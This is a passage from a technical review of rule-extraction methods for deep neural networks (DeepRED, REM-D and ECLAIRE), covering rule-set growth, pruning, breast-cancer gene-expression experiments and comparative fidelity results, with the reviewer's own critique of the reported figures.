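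Zilke and colleagues say that four examples are enough only "in the best case", and the table shows why. In these examples, x3 is always the opposite of x1, so all four units in the first hidden layer offer the same gain when C4.5 looks for the first test for p. This includes B34 and N34, which have no link to p. If C4.5 chooses B34 and then B12, it produces IF NOT B34 AND NOT B12 THEN p, which fits all four examples but is wrong for the input 0000. Similar ties occur when C4.5 chooses tests on the inputs. The problem arises because DeepRED lets each tree test every unit in the layer below. If it allowed only those with non-zero weights, the four examples would always suffice for this network.

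### How substitution multiplies the rules

If a premise has t terms and each term has k rules, term-wise substitution turns the premise into kᵗ premises. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of two terms with N1 and N2 rules, which produce N1 × N2 rules after substitution. REM-D, a successor to DeepRED that uses C5.0, substitutes terms the same way.

The growth compounds because the new premises are longer as well as more numerous. Suppose each replacement premise also has t terms. After one merge there are kᵗ premises with t² terms each, and at the next merge each of these splits into k to the power t². After L merges, the number of rules is

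k^(t + t² + … + t^L).

Even with only two rules per term and two terms per rule, the count soon gets out of hand.

| Merges | Rules | Terms in each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 16 |
| 4 | about 1.07 billion | 32 |

These are worst-case numbers, before any deletions. The four-input XOR also takes three merges, but DeepRED never handles more than 24 combinations at once. The same few units recur in the premises, so most combinations are contradictory or redundant, and DeepRED removes them before the next merge. It can remove fewer combinations when a network's trees use many different units.

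The explosion comes from flattening the rules. Before merging, DeepRED has a layered logic program, which stays small. For XOR with eight inputs, a program with one rule for each "both", "neither" and XOR unit needs 21 rules and 42 terms. The flat version needs 128 rules and 1,024 terms, because changing any one input changes the answer, so every premise must mention all eight.

DeepRED discards the intermediate rules after merging. Zilke considered using brackets in the final rules to show which hidden unit contributed each part. He left this for later work, partly because some redundant terms would have to stay, and partly because rules about deeper layers become hard to understand anyway. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* similarly notes that explaining a deep network's features from end to end takes a hierarchy of rules, which seems impractical.

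Someone interested in only one hidden unit can avoid much of the merging. Zilke suggests cutting off the layers after it, so that the unit becomes the output, and running the extractor on the remaining network. Cutting off the first layers as well gives a description of the unit in terms of an earlier hidden layer instead of the inputs.

### Removing inputs before extraction

Fewer inputs mean smaller trees in the first layer, where the last and largest merge takes place. DeepRED can therefore start by pruning inputs, using a method from RxREN, a pedagogical extractor that Augasta and Kathirvalavakumar published in 2012. RxREN sets one input at a time to zero and counts how many examples the network then gets wrong. It removes the inputs that matter least, without retraining the network, as long as accuracy stays within a limit the user sets.

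Zilke first tried this on a network for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each.

| Inputs kept | Error on test examples |
|---|---|
| 784 | 4.67% |
| 657 | 4.63% |
| 580 | 4.95% |
| 465 | 6.84% |
| 355 | 12.45% |

Removing 204 of the network's inputs, about a quarter, raised its error by less than 0.3 percentage points. Removing only the first 127 lowered the error slightly.

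Zilke also considered using the pruning step of another extractor, FERNN, which removes hidden units and links. He didn't adopt it because DeepRED already ignores unused hidden units, and with large datasets FERNN's criterion for links allowed no removals for most units.

### Five networks and a C4.5 baseline

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks and knew of no earlier extractor tested explicitly on deep networks. Two of the five were trained on real data, one to tell zeros from other digits in MNIST and the other to tell one letter from the rest using 16 measured features. Two more were trained on artificial problems, artif-I and artif-II. The fifth was the hand-built XOR network, extended to eight inputs.

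The baseline was C4.5 trained on the network's answers to the same examples. Apart from DeepRED's usual deletions, neither method simplified its final rules. The experimenters varied C4.5's stopping rules, the share of training examples used (10% to 100%) and, for DeepRED only, the permitted loss of accuracy from pruning inputs (none, 5% or 10%). They stopped any run that used more than 10,000 megabytes of memory or took longer than 24 hours.

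| Network | Units per layer | Network accuracy | DeepRED runs | Aborted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784-10-5-2 | 98.8% | 21 | 17 |
| Letter | 16-40-30-26 | 97.3% | 36 | 10 |
| artif-I | 5-10-5-2 | 99.4% | 36 | 25 |
| artif-II | 5-10-5-2 | 99.0% | 36 | 13 |
| XOR | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 100% | 12 | 0 |

Of the 141 runs, 65 (46%) failed. Of these, 54 ran out of memory, which Zilke traced in every case to the merging step. Most of these memory failures happened during the first merge, in networks with only two hidden layers. The other 11 runs exceeded the time limit, mostly while C4.5 was building trees from large training sets.

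On MNIST, only four runs succeeded, all with pruning. One run without pruning extracted 275,104 rules from a tenth of the training examples, but 24 hours weren't enough to compute their fidelity. The successful runs gave poor results. One produced a single term with 87% fidelity, and another needed 120,426 terms to reach 94%, while the baseline reached about 94% with eight terms.

In every comparison where both settings finished, pruning that allowed a 5% loss of accuracy gave fewer terms than no pruning, with no clear trend towards lower fidelity. More training examples often lowered DeepRED's fidelity on artif-II and the letter problem, and Zilke and colleagues could not explain why.

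DeepRED won on artif-I and lost on artif-II. Both problems have five features. The first, x1, is 0, 0.5 or 1, the second, x2, is a multiple of 0.25 from 0 to 1, and the other three are random numbers between 0 and 1. In artif-I, an example belongs to class 2 if any of these rules applies, and otherwise to class 1:

- IF x1 = x2 THEN class 2
- IF x1 > x2 AND x3 > 0.4 THEN class 2
- IF x3 > x4 AND x4 > x5 AND x2 > 0 THEN class 2

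In artif-II, the condition x5 > 0.8 replaces the third rule, and a tree can easily express the whole problem. The baseline's rules were shorter and more faithful to the network than DeepRED's on this problem.

For artif-I, one DeepRED run described class 1 with four rules and 12 terms, at a fidelity of about 93%. A comparable baseline result needed 35 rules and 265 terms for about 92%. Each row of this table gives the premise of one DeepRED rule:

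| Rule for class 1 | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | at most 0 | above 0, at most 0.5 | any |
| Second | at most 0.5 | above 0.5 | any |
| Third | above 0, at most 0.5 | at most 0.25 | at most 0.38 |
| Fourth | above 0 | at most 0.75 | at most 0.38 |

As printed, the fourth rule covers everything the third does. But Zilke reports that omitting any one of the four rules lowers fidelity by at least four percentage points, so the fourth rule should probably require x1 > 0.5.

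Zilke and colleagues suggest that DeepRED used the network's internal structure to find this compact description, but pruning seems to be a simpler explanation. DeepRED's rules capture the first two rules of the problem well but contain nothing of the third, which uses comparisons that are difficult for trees to represent, because pruning had removed x4 and x5. About 7% of all examples are decided by the third rule alone, so ignoring it and getting everything else right gives an accuracy of about 93%, which matches DeepRED's fidelity. The baseline had no pruning and used many small splits to approximate the third rule. C4.5 might have found equally short rules if given the same three inputs, but the experimenters didn't test this.

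Extracted rule sets with fewer than 200 terms were also less accurate than the networks on all four trained problems. Zilke concludes that the rules should be used to explain a network, not to replace it. Towell and Shavlik, by contrast, had found that MofN's rules were at least as accurate as their networks.

### The eight-input XOR result

DeepRED's clearest success was on XOR. With 150 training examples, about 59% of the 256 possible inputs, it extracted rules that matched the network perfectly on the unseen examples. The rules had 1,024 terms, the minimum for a flat rule set. With 75 examples, fidelity was still above 90%.

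The baseline never did better than 50%. If the path to a leaf skips even one input, the leaf covers equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases. If the training examples in that leaf are mostly "yes", the unseen cases are mostly "no", and the tree gets most of them wrong.

The result shows that hidden layers can contain information that makes extraction much easier. But Zilke built this network by hand, because training one on XOR is difficult, and gave it the structure that DeepRED exploits. Every hidden unit computes a simple function of two units below it and all other links are missing, a structure that training rarely produces.

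The baseline was also weaker than a pedagogical method has to be. It used only the network's outputs on the training examples, although a pedagogical method can also query the network on other inputs, as TREPAN does. With 256 possible input combinations, an extractor could query all of them, and Zilke and colleagues acknowledge that C4.5 would then find the correct rules. DeepRED's advantage would matter more with forty input variables, where listing every combination is impractical, but the flat rule set would then need 2³⁹ rules.

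All five tasks also had two classes, and the experimenters extracted rules for only one output of each network. The results therefore don't show how DeepRED performs with many classes, when it has to repeat the whole procedure for each class.

### Retraining the network to make extraction easier

González and colleagues tested whether the XOR result carries over to trained networks. They used backpropagation to train fully connected networks with the same numbers of units per layer, in some cases on all the input combinations. DeepRED failed on these networks. When it was given only some of the combinations, most of the logic ended up in the rules between the inputs and the first hidden layer. These rules involved most of the inputs and overfitted the examples. Accuracy on unseen inputs never exceeded 50% and fell as DeepRED received more examples, as it does for C4.5.

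They therefore tried to give trained networks some of the properties of the hand-built one. Their first method removes links one at a time, starting with those between units that still have many other links. It sets a link's weight to zero and retrains the network. If accuracy recovers to within one percentage point of the original, the link stays removed. Otherwise, the method restores it and tries the next one.

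The second method pushes activations towards the extremes, so that one threshold per unit is enough to describe it. The hidden units here use a squashing function with outputs between −1 and 1. If r is the average size of a unit's activation, ignoring its sign, and ρ is the target of 0.99, the training error gains a penalty for each hidden unit:

ρ·log(ρ/r) + (1 − ρ)·log((1 − ρ)/(1 − r)).

With natural logarithms, a unit whose activations have an average size of 0.5 adds 0.64 to the penalty, and one with an average of 0.95 adds 0.02. The method gradually increases the penalty's weight until accuracy starts to fall.

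The tests used twenty Boolean functions with six to fourteen inputs, one of which was eight-input parity. All the networks had three hidden layers and reproduced their function perfectly before retraining. One of the functions is on when x1, x3 and x5 are all on, or when x2 is on and x0, x3, x4 and x5 are all off. After both kinds of retraining, DeepRED's intermediate rules for it amount to this logic program, with letters in place of the thresholds on hidden units:

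- IF x1 AND x3 THEN A
- IF x5 THEN B
- IF x2 AND NOT x3 THEN C
- IF NOT x0 AND NOT x4 THEN D
- IF A AND B THEN E
- IF C AND D AND NOT B THEN F
- IF E THEN yes
- IF F THEN yes

The rules from the original network reduce to the same function once all terms are substituted, but their intermediate concepts are much harder to follow. They need 35 terms to describe the first hidden layer, compared with eight for the retrained network. In the retrained network, E and F describe the same hidden unit at its lowest and highest activations, so one unit can stand for more than one idea.

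To test generalisation, González and colleagues gave DeepRED only part of the input combinations and measured accuracy on the rest. With half of the combinations or fewer, DeepRED applied to networks that had not been retrained did not differ significantly in accuracy from C4.5 trained directly on inputs and outputs. After link removal, DeepRED was significantly more accurate than C4.5 with 10%, 25% and 50% of the combinations. With 25%, it beat C4.5 on 16 of the 20 functions. Networks retrained in both ways gave similar results.

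The two methods partly work against each other. Removing links concentrates the logic in fewer units, which then take on more intermediate values. When the rules could use only one threshold per unit, removing links without adding the penalty sharply reduced accuracy. Adding the penalty prevented this drop, but the network then kept many more of its links.

Parity, the problem that had prompted the work, remained unsolved, with accuracy on unseen inputs at 50% or below for every variant. DeepRED has therefore solved parity only on a network designed for that problem, and the comparison with C4.5 suggests that ordinary training often produces networks with little structure that DeepRED can use.

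Retraining also changes which network the rules describe. A network that has lost most of its links can give different answers from the original on some inputs, so its rules are a less reliable guide to the original's mistakes. This hardly matters to a developer who will deploy the retrained network, but it removes much of the reason for extracting rules to audit a network already in use.

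## REM-D: rules from deep networks for breast cancer data

*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) changes DeepRED to extract rules from networks trained on cancer patients' genetic data and leaves the networks as they are, whereas González and colleagues changed the network to suit DeepRED. In the paper's Rule Extraction Methodology (REM), REM-D extracts rules from deep networks, and REM-T extracts them from decision trees and random forests, which are groups of trees that vote. Both produce IF-THEN rules in the same format, so a hospital could use a network for one kind of data and a tree for another, then pool the rules.

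Medical AI systems explain predictions more often by listing the most influential features than by giving rules. Shams and colleagues cite studies in which such lists were easy to manipulate and did not reliably help people understand the model.

### What REM-D changes in DeepRED

Like DeepRED, REM-D works backward from the output one class at a time and uses term-wise substitution. It replaces DeepRED's tree learner, C4.5, with C5.0, which is faster, needs less memory and builds smaller rule sets. REM-D also uses C5.0's winnowing option to discard unimportant features before growing the tree.

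The other change is the order of the steps. DeepRED extracts the rules between all pairs of layers, stores them and merges them at the end. REM-D merges each batch as soon as it is available and deletes contradictory rules and redundant terms before moving down a layer.

Suppose the rule for a class is IF h1 > 0.5 AND h2 > 0.5, and the trees describe these two terms using units g1 and g2 in the layer below:

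- IF g1 > 0.7 THEN h1 > 0.5
- IF g1 ≤ 0.2 AND g2 > 0.4 THEN h1 > 0.5
- IF g1 > 0.6 THEN h2 > 0.5

DeepRED would next grow a tree for each of the four terms about g1 and g2, but REM-D merges first. One combination requires g1 to be both at most 0.2 and above 0.6, so REM-D deletes it. In the other, g1 > 0.6 is redundant because g1 > 0.7 implies it. Only IF g1 > 0.7 remains, so REM-D grows one tree instead of four. DeepRED would reach the same final rules with the same tree learner, but with more work and more rules in memory.

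Merging early doesn't make the merge smaller, so the number of premises can still grow exponentially. Most of DeepRED's memory failures happened during the first merge, and the new order alone probably wouldn't have prevented them. C5.0's smaller trees may help more.

Shams and colleagues also calculate how many trees REM-D could need. A tree grown from n examples has at most n − 1 tests, and each test can supply a new term that needs its own tree. With k hidden layers, this gives up to

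1 + (n − 1) + (n − 1)² + … + (n − 1)^k

trees per class, or over 1.8 million for 1,355 patients and two hidden layers. This bound is looser than necessary. A layer of m units can supply only about 2·m·n different terms, however deep the network is, because each unit has at most n useful thresholds. The exponential growth from substitution remains, though. Shams and colleagues rely on C5.0's pruning to keep real cases far below the worst case, and suggest shallower trees or samples of the patients and features for large problems.

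### Two predictions from gene activity

The experiments used METABRIC, a public dataset of 1,980 breast cancer patients. The inputs were mRNA expression levels, which measure how active each gene is in the tumour, scaled from 0 to 1.

The first task was to predict the histological subtype, which pathologists determine from images of the tumour tissue. The two most common subtypes are invasive ductal carcinoma (IDC) and invasive lobular carcinoma (ILC), and 1,694 patients had one of these. The second task was to predict the immunohistochemical subtype, here whether the tumour has oestrogen receptors (ER+) or not (ER−). Knowing this helps doctors decide on hormone therapy.

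For both tasks, Shams and colleagues used the 1,000 genes that an earlier study had linked to breast cancer. For the histological task, they added four genes already known to differ between IDC and ILC. Both networks had two hidden layers, with 128 and 16 units. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation.

| Measure | Histological subtype | ER status |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,547 IDC, 147 ILC | 1,506 ER+, 474 ER− |
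| Accuracy of always choosing the larger class | 91.3% | 76.1% |
| Network accuracy | 88.2% | 95.7% |
| REM-D accuracy | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| REM-D fidelity | 88.4% | 92.6% |
| Rules (median) | 137 | 103 |
| Terms per rule (median) | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Extraction time (median) | 144 s | 101 s |

The ER rules work reasonably well, although they score 3.6 percentage points below the network. On the histological task, both the network and the rules are less accurate than a program that labels every patient "IDC".

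The network can still be useful. Shams and colleagues gave the classes different weights in training and chose the network by its AUC, which here is the probability that the model gives a random ILC patient a higher ILC score than a random IDC patient. Guessing scores 0.5. The network reached 0.79, a decision tree 0.69 and a random forest 0.61, although the forest had the highest accuracy (91.7%). But the paper gives only accuracy and fidelity for the extracted rules, and neither shows whether the rules still recognise ILC, which is the hard part of the task.

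As with TREPAN, we can calculate from these averages that the rules repeat about half of the network's mistakes for the histological subtype and 57% for ER status, so they are an incomplete guide to the network's errors.

Shams and colleagues did not run another rule extractor for comparison. They considered a direct comparison with DeepRED impossible because of its time and memory demands, and they did not try C5.0 on the network's predictions alone. The experiments therefore don't show that using the hidden layers helped. The scores may also be slightly too high. For each task, the researchers tried four values for the minimum number of patients per leaf and kept the one that gave the most accurate rules, but they don't describe a separate group of patients for making this choice.

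### From 6 rules to 240

The medians hide large differences between the five folds.

| Task and fold | Network accuracy | REM-D accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Terms per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histological, 1 | 90.3% | 88.8% | 90.3% | 155 | 4.3 |
| Histological, 2 | 90.6% | 88.5% | 89.1% | 6 | 1.8 |
| Histological, 3 | 87.0% | 86.7% | 86.1% | 137 | 7.7 |
| Histological, 4 | 90.8% | 90.2% | 92.9% | 18 | 2.4 |
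| Histological, 5 | 82.5% | 88.8% | 83.7% | 240 | 6.6 |
| ER status, 1 | 95.0% | 92.7% | 93.2% | 178 | 5.1 |
| ER status, 2 | 95.5% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 103 | 5.1 |
| ER status, 3 | 95.5% | 94.9% | 94.4% | 182 | 5.4 |
| ER status, 4 | 95.7% | 89.6% | 91.9% | 14 | 2.9 |
| ER status, 5 | 97.0% | 88.9% | 88.4% | 17 | 3.0 |

Shams and colleagues hypothesize that training can produce networks that are about equally accurate but not equally interpretable, and that the more interpretable ones yield fewer rules in less time. They do not measure interpretability separately, so their only evidence that the networks differ in it is the difference in rule counts it is meant to explain. The extractor could also cause that difference, since substitution can turn a small difference between trees near the output into a large one in the final number of rules. Running REM-D several times on one network, with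 slightly different samples of patients, would help separate the two explanations.

They also suggest that larger rule sets generalise less well because their rules are longer and more specific. The histological results partly support this, since the largest set has the lowest fidelity, but the ER results are evidence against it, because the two small sets are the least accurate. Shams and colleagues plan to control the number of rules by training networks that a small decision tree can approximate.

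### One patient's prediction

REM-D classifies a patient by a majority vote among the satisfied rules, which also serve as the explanation. Shams and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient whose gene values are random numbers between 0 and 1. This patient satisfies four rules, all of which predict IDC. Each row of this table gives the premise of one rule:

| Rule for IDC | CDH1 | IMPAD1 | PSMD7 | Other genes |
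|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.32 | above 0.48 | above 0.58 | any |
| Second | above 0.25 | above 0.45 | any | TBPL1 above 0.4 |
| Third | above 0.32 | any | above 0.66 | any |
| Fourth | above 0.4 | any | any | XPR1 above 0.56, ARF1 above 0.2 |

The vote is 4 to 0 for IDC, and a reader can see from the rules what could change it. If the patient's CDH1 value fell to 0.3, only the second rule would still apply, and rules that require a low CDH1 value could begin to apply. One of them predicts ILC if MTUS1 is above 0.5, CDH1 is at most 0.33, ABAT is at most 0.24, RECQL4 is at most 0.13 and AURKA is at most 0.12.

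Every rule uses CDH1 and two also use PSMD7, so the four votes are not independent evidence. The explanation applies to the rule set, whose predictions differ from the network's for about one patient in nine.

### Pooling rules from networks and trees

REM-T turns each path through a tree into a rule, as C4.5 does, and removes redundant terms. Shams and colleagues used it on a decision tree that predicts ER status from 13 clinical variables, such as age, tumour size and treatment. The tree gave about 29 rules with an average accuracy of 81%.

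Merging them with the network's rules means pooling both sets and taking a vote of all the rules. This raised the average accuracy from 92.1% to 93.3%, still below the network's 95.7%. Most of the gain came from the two folds where REM-D had extracted only 14 and 17 rules. In the other three folds, merging added at most one percentage point.

The clinical variables also include the chemotherapy and hormone therapy that each patient received. Doctors choose these treatments partly on the basis of ER status, so the tree can infer ER status from the treatments. One of its rules predicts ER− from tumour grade and two treatment variables. Such a rule would be of little use for a patient whose doctors have not yet chosen a treatment.

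Shams and colleagues also describe adding rules from medical guidelines. In their hypothetical example, the pooled rules predict a patient's ER status, and a rule from a cancer-staging guideline uses this prediction, along with tumour grade, spread and other facts, to derive the stage. Together, the rules would form a logic program with more than one layer, unlike REM-D's own flat output. They did not test this combination on patients.

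### Letting clinicians rank and edit the rules

A clinician can also name genes that deserve more attention. REM first scores each rule by

score = (c − w)/(c + w) + c/(w + 4) + c/L,

where c and w are the numbers of training patients that the rule classifies correctly and wrongly, and L is its number of terms. A rule that uses a preferred gene gets a bonus, which was 2.5 in the main test. For a five-term rule with five correct cases and no errors, the bonus raises the score from 3.25 to 5.75. For a four-term rule with 100 correct cases and five errors, it only raises the score from 37.0 to 39.5. The bonus therefore mainly promotes rules that apply to few patients.

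Shams and colleagues tested this by picking four genes at random and treating them as an expert's choice. Three of the four appeared more often in the top 70% of the rules afterward. This confirms that the formula works as intended, but a test with random genes cannot show whether medical knowledge improves the rules. Ranking also affects the predictions of a majority vote only if the user then drops low-ranked rules or gives rules different weights.

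### Checking the rules against biology

Shams and colleagues took the 50 genes that appeared most often in the IDC rules and used standard bioinformatics tools to find biological processes in which these genes are over-represented. These processes mainly involved the cell cycle and the maintenance of telomeres, the ends of chromosomes.

This is weak evidence that the rules capture the difference between IDC and ILC. Nearly all the input genes were chosen because researchers had already linked them to breast cancer, so many selections of 50 genes from the list might point to processes such as cell division. Shams and colleagues report no comparison with random selections from the same genes. The gene counts also pool the rules from all five folds, and 43% of those rules come from the fifth fold, which had the least accurate network.

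The result for CDH1 is more convincing. It was the most common gene in the rules, and earlier studies had found it to be less active in ILC tumours. All the IDC rules that use CDH1 require it to be above a threshold, and close to 80% of the ILC rules that use it require it to be below a threshold. It was one of the four genes added because of a known difference, so this is a rediscovery, but REM-D did pick it out from over a thousand inputs. The other three added genes, MKI67, FOXA1 and PTEN, aren't among the 50 most frequent.

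Shams and colleagues described the rule sets as "biologically relevant" in the abstract of their first version, in January 2021. The abstract of the April version no longer includes this claim.

### Later use of REM

A shorter version of the work appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference as *Interpretable Data Analysis for Bench-to-Bedside Research*. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then retested REM-D on both METABRIC tasks when they introduced ECLAIRE. Their software library, *REMIX*, builds on the REM code and includes REM-T and a multi-threaded version of REM-D. The library shows the rules behind each prediction and lets users delete rules. Its documentation recommends ECLAIRE instead of REM-D for large networks or datasets, because REM-D may take too long.

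Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, use REM-D as a baseline for their own extractor, which avoids the merging step by keeping the rules between layers as a logic program. Their data had ten random features, and the class depended on the XOR of the first two after rounding. Across five network designs, their program was more accurate than the rules from REM-D, DeepRED and ECLAIRE. However, all five networks had a single hidden layer, so REM-D needed few merges and the comparison provides little evidence of how well it works on deeper networks.

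## ECLAIRE: replacing whole premises instead of single terms

REM-D still replaces each term of a premise separately and multiplies out the combinations, which is why DeepRED's rule sets grow so large. ECLAIRE (Efficient CLAuse-wIse Rule Extraction) avoids this step by learning input rules for a whole premise at once. It also goes from each hidden layer straight to the inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented it in 2021 at a NeurIPS workshop on explainable AI for debugging.

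### Two rounds of trees for each hidden layer

ECLAIRE needs a trained network and a set of examples, which don't have to come with true labels.

1. Run every example through the network, and record the activations of all hidden layers and the network's answer.
2. Take one hidden layer. Let C5.0 learn a tree that predicts the network's answer from that layer's activations, and turn the tree into rules.
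3. For each of these rules, label every example by whether the rule's whole premise holds.
4. Let C5.0 learn a second tree that predicts this label from the inputs. Keep only the paths that end in "true", and give each one the conclusion of the rule from step 2.
5. Do the same for every other hidden layer, and pool all the resulting rules.
6. Classify a new example by a majority vote of the rules it satisfies, or by a default label if it satisfies none.

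Steps 3 and 4 are clause-wise substitution, where "clause" means the premise. After the same first round of trees as CRED, ECLAIRE grows one tree per premise instead of one per term. The tree in step 2 covers all classes together, whereas DeepRED and REM-D start again for each class. Like DeepRED and REM-D, ECLAIRE learns only from recorded activations, so its rules are not guaranteed to hold for other inputs.

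Each hidden layer contributes roughly one vote per example. An example falls in exactly one leaf of a layer's tree, so it satisfies exactly one of that layer's premises. If the input rules matched these premises perfectly, each layer would contribute exactly one vote. In practice the match is imperfect, so a layer can contribute several votes or none.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare ECLAIRE with a random forest, which reduces overfitting by combining trees grown from different samples and features. ECLAIRE's trees see the same examples in d different representations, where d is the number of hidden layers. The comparison is only partly apt because all the layers are computed from the same inputs, so their trees' errors probably overlap more than those in a random forest. The extra representations also add no new examples, unlike TREPAN's queries.

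### Sixty-four rules or one tree

Suppose the first round produces the rule IF h1 > 0.5 AND h2 ≤ 0.3 AND h3 > 0.7 THEN class 1, and that each of the three terms takes four input rules to describe. Term-wise substitution then gives up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules.

Clause-wise substitution adds one column to the table of examples, marked "true" wherever all three terms hold. C5.0 learns one tree for this column. If five of its leaves are "true", the premise becomes five rules. The number of rules depends on how complicated the premise's region of the input space is, and doesn't multiply with each added term. With ten such premises, the term-wise method could produce 640 rules, while the clause-wise method would produce 50.

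Errors also accumulate less in ECLAIRE. If a premise has three terms and each term's tree is wrong on 3% of the examples, their combination can be wrong on up to 9%, and DeepRED combines trees this way at every layer. ECLAIRE has two approximations between the inputs and the answer, however deep the network is.

### A premise that is harder than its terms

Learning a whole premise can also be harder than learning its terms. Trieu and Son give the activations of a small network trained on two-input XOR, which can be used to test this by hand. The table shows two units, here called u and v, one from each of the network's two hidden layers.

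| x1 | x2 | u (first layer) | v (second layer) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.223 | −0.441 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.746 | −0.231 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.521 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.923 | −0.372 | no |

Using u alone, C5.0 can separate the answers with three rules:

- IF u ≤ 0.223 THEN no
- IF u > 0.746 THEN no
- IF u > 0.223 AND u ≤ 0.746 THEN yes

The first premise holds only when both inputs are off, and the second only when both are on. A tree can learn either from the inputs without difficulty. The third premise holds for the two remaining cases, so learning it from the inputs means learning XOR, where no single test has any gain. The second hidden layer doesn't help. Its tree splits v at −0.372, and both resulting premises are again XOR or its opposite. ECLAIRE is left with two useful rules:

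- IF NOT x1 AND NOT x2 THEN no
- IF x1 AND x2 THEN no

These are right on all four inputs if the default label is "yes", but on only two if it is "no".

Term-wise substitution works for the third premise. The term u > 0.223 holds when at least one input is on, and u ≤ 0.746 holds when at least one is off. A tree can learn both terms, and combining them leaves only the two correct rules, IF x1 AND NOT x2 THEN yes and IF NOT x1 AND x2 THEN yes.

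So ECLAIRE gains from a hidden layer when the layer splits a class into parts that are easier to learn than the class itself, as the first layer of this network does for "no". When a layer has already gathered a whole class into one region, as the second layer has, the second round of trees has to solve the same problem as a black-box method.

### The runtime theorem

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that ECLAIRE's running time grows only polynomially. Let N be the number of examples, d the number of hidden layers and m the largest number of activations in any layer. If the tree learner's time grows at most as N^p · m^q, with p and q positive whole numbers, then ECLAIRE's grows at most as

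d · N^max(3, p+1) · m^q.

C5.0's time grows as N² · m, so with C5.0 the bound is d · N³ · m.

The bound comes from counting the work for one layer. A tree grown from N examples has at most N leaves, so step 2 yields at most N rules, each with at most N − 1 terms. For each rule, ECLAIRE checks the premise on all N examples, which takes fewer than N² comparisons. It then grows a tree on the inputs, which takes time of order N² · m, and copies out the resulting rules, which takes fewer than N² steps. Growing the tree takes the longest, and doing it up to N times takes time of order N³ · m. Repeating this for d layers gives the bound.

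The work therefore grows only linearly with the depth d, whereas the worst case for DeepRED and REM-D is exponential. The theorem does not cover the quality of the rules, and the time can still grow with the cube of the number of examples, so doubling the examples can multiply it by eight.

A similar counting argument limits the size of the rule set. Every "true" leaf in step 4 contains at least one example that satisfies the premise in question, and each example satisfies only one premise per layer. A layer can therefore contribute at most N rules, and the whole network at most d · N. With 800 training examples and three hidden layers, as in the XOR experiment below, the limit is 2,400 rules, compared with the average of 3,337 that REM-D produced on that problem.

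ECLAIRE can also process the layers in parallel, because for each one it needs only that layer's activations, the inputs and the network's answers, which it records at the start. DeepRED and REM-D can't do this, because the rules for one layer determine which terms they have to describe in the layer below.

### Six tasks

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D and DeepRED*, the only two earlier decompositional methods they knew of that work on any deep network. DeepRED* is a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0 in place of C4.5, and they used it because no up-to-date implementation of the original existed. They also included PedC5.0 (C5.0 trained on the network's answers) and C5.0 trained on the true labels.

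| Task | Examples | Features | Units per hidden layer | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1,000 | 10 | 64-32-16 | 96.6% |
| MB-ER | 1,980 | 1,000 | 128-16 | 97.9% |
| MB-HIST | 1,695 | 1,004 | 128-16 | 91.2% |
| MAGIC | 19,020 | 10 | 64-32-16 | 86.3% |
| MiniBooNE | 130,065 | 50 | 128-64-32-16-8 | 97.9% (as printed) |
| Letters | 20,000 | 16 | 128-64 | 95.0% |

The class in the XOR task depends only on the first two features, as in Trieu and Son's test. MB-ER and MB-HIST are the two METABRIC predictions from the REM-D experiments. MAGIC and MiniBooNE are particle physics tasks that involve distinguishing a signal from background, gamma rays in MAGIC and electron neutrinos in MiniBooNE. Letters has 26 classes.

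The network accuracy printed for MiniBooNE must be wrong. It is identical to the MB-ER figure, and it is too high to be consistent with the results for ECLAIRE's rules. On MiniBooNE, the rules have an accuracy of 91.4% and a fidelity of 94.6%. They disagree with the network on 5.4% of examples, so the network's accuracy can't exceed 96.8%.

All results are averages over five-fold cross-validation, run on a laptop. ECLAIRE used up to six threads, and every run had a six-hour limit.

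| Measure | XOR | MB-ER | MB-HIST | MAGIC | MiniBooNE | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, DeepRED* | 88.1% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 81.0% | 86.4% | 4.1% |
| Fidelity, REM-D | 88.2% | 92.3% | 89.4% | 81.1% | 87.3% | 4.0% |
| Fidelity, ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 94.6% | 55.7% |
| Fidelity, PedC5.0 | 53.0% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.4% | 94.1% | 60.3% |
| Rules, DeepRED* | 9,150 | 4,141 | 599 | 5,143 | 263 | 16,203 |
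| Rules, REM-D | 3,337 | 1,573 | 71 | 3,617 | 1,183 | 13,144 |
| Rules, ECLAIRE | 87 | 48 | 30 | 396 | 1,485 | 1,219 |
| Rules, PedC5.0 | 1 | 22 | 13 | 58 | 151 | 468 |
| Seconds, DeepRED* | 391 | 329 | 523 | 708 | 3,983 | 2,849 |
| Seconds, REM-D | 116 | 155 | 129 | 356 | 2,981 | 1,577 |
| Seconds, ECLAIRE | 4 | 61 | 54 | 58 | 2,931 | 473 |
| Seconds, PedC5.0 | 0.2 | 21 | 17 | 3 | 87 | 5 |

ECLAIRE is clearly better than the two earlier decompositional methods, REM-D and DeepRED*. Its fidelity is higher on every task except MB-HIST, where all the methods are level, and it usually needs far fewer rules. On Letters, the other two do no better than guessing among 26 classes. On XOR, ECLAIRE's rules rarely use the eight irrelevant features, while many of the other two methods' rules do. But ECLAIRE still needs 87 rules, with an average of three terms, for a problem that four two-term rules describe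 completely.

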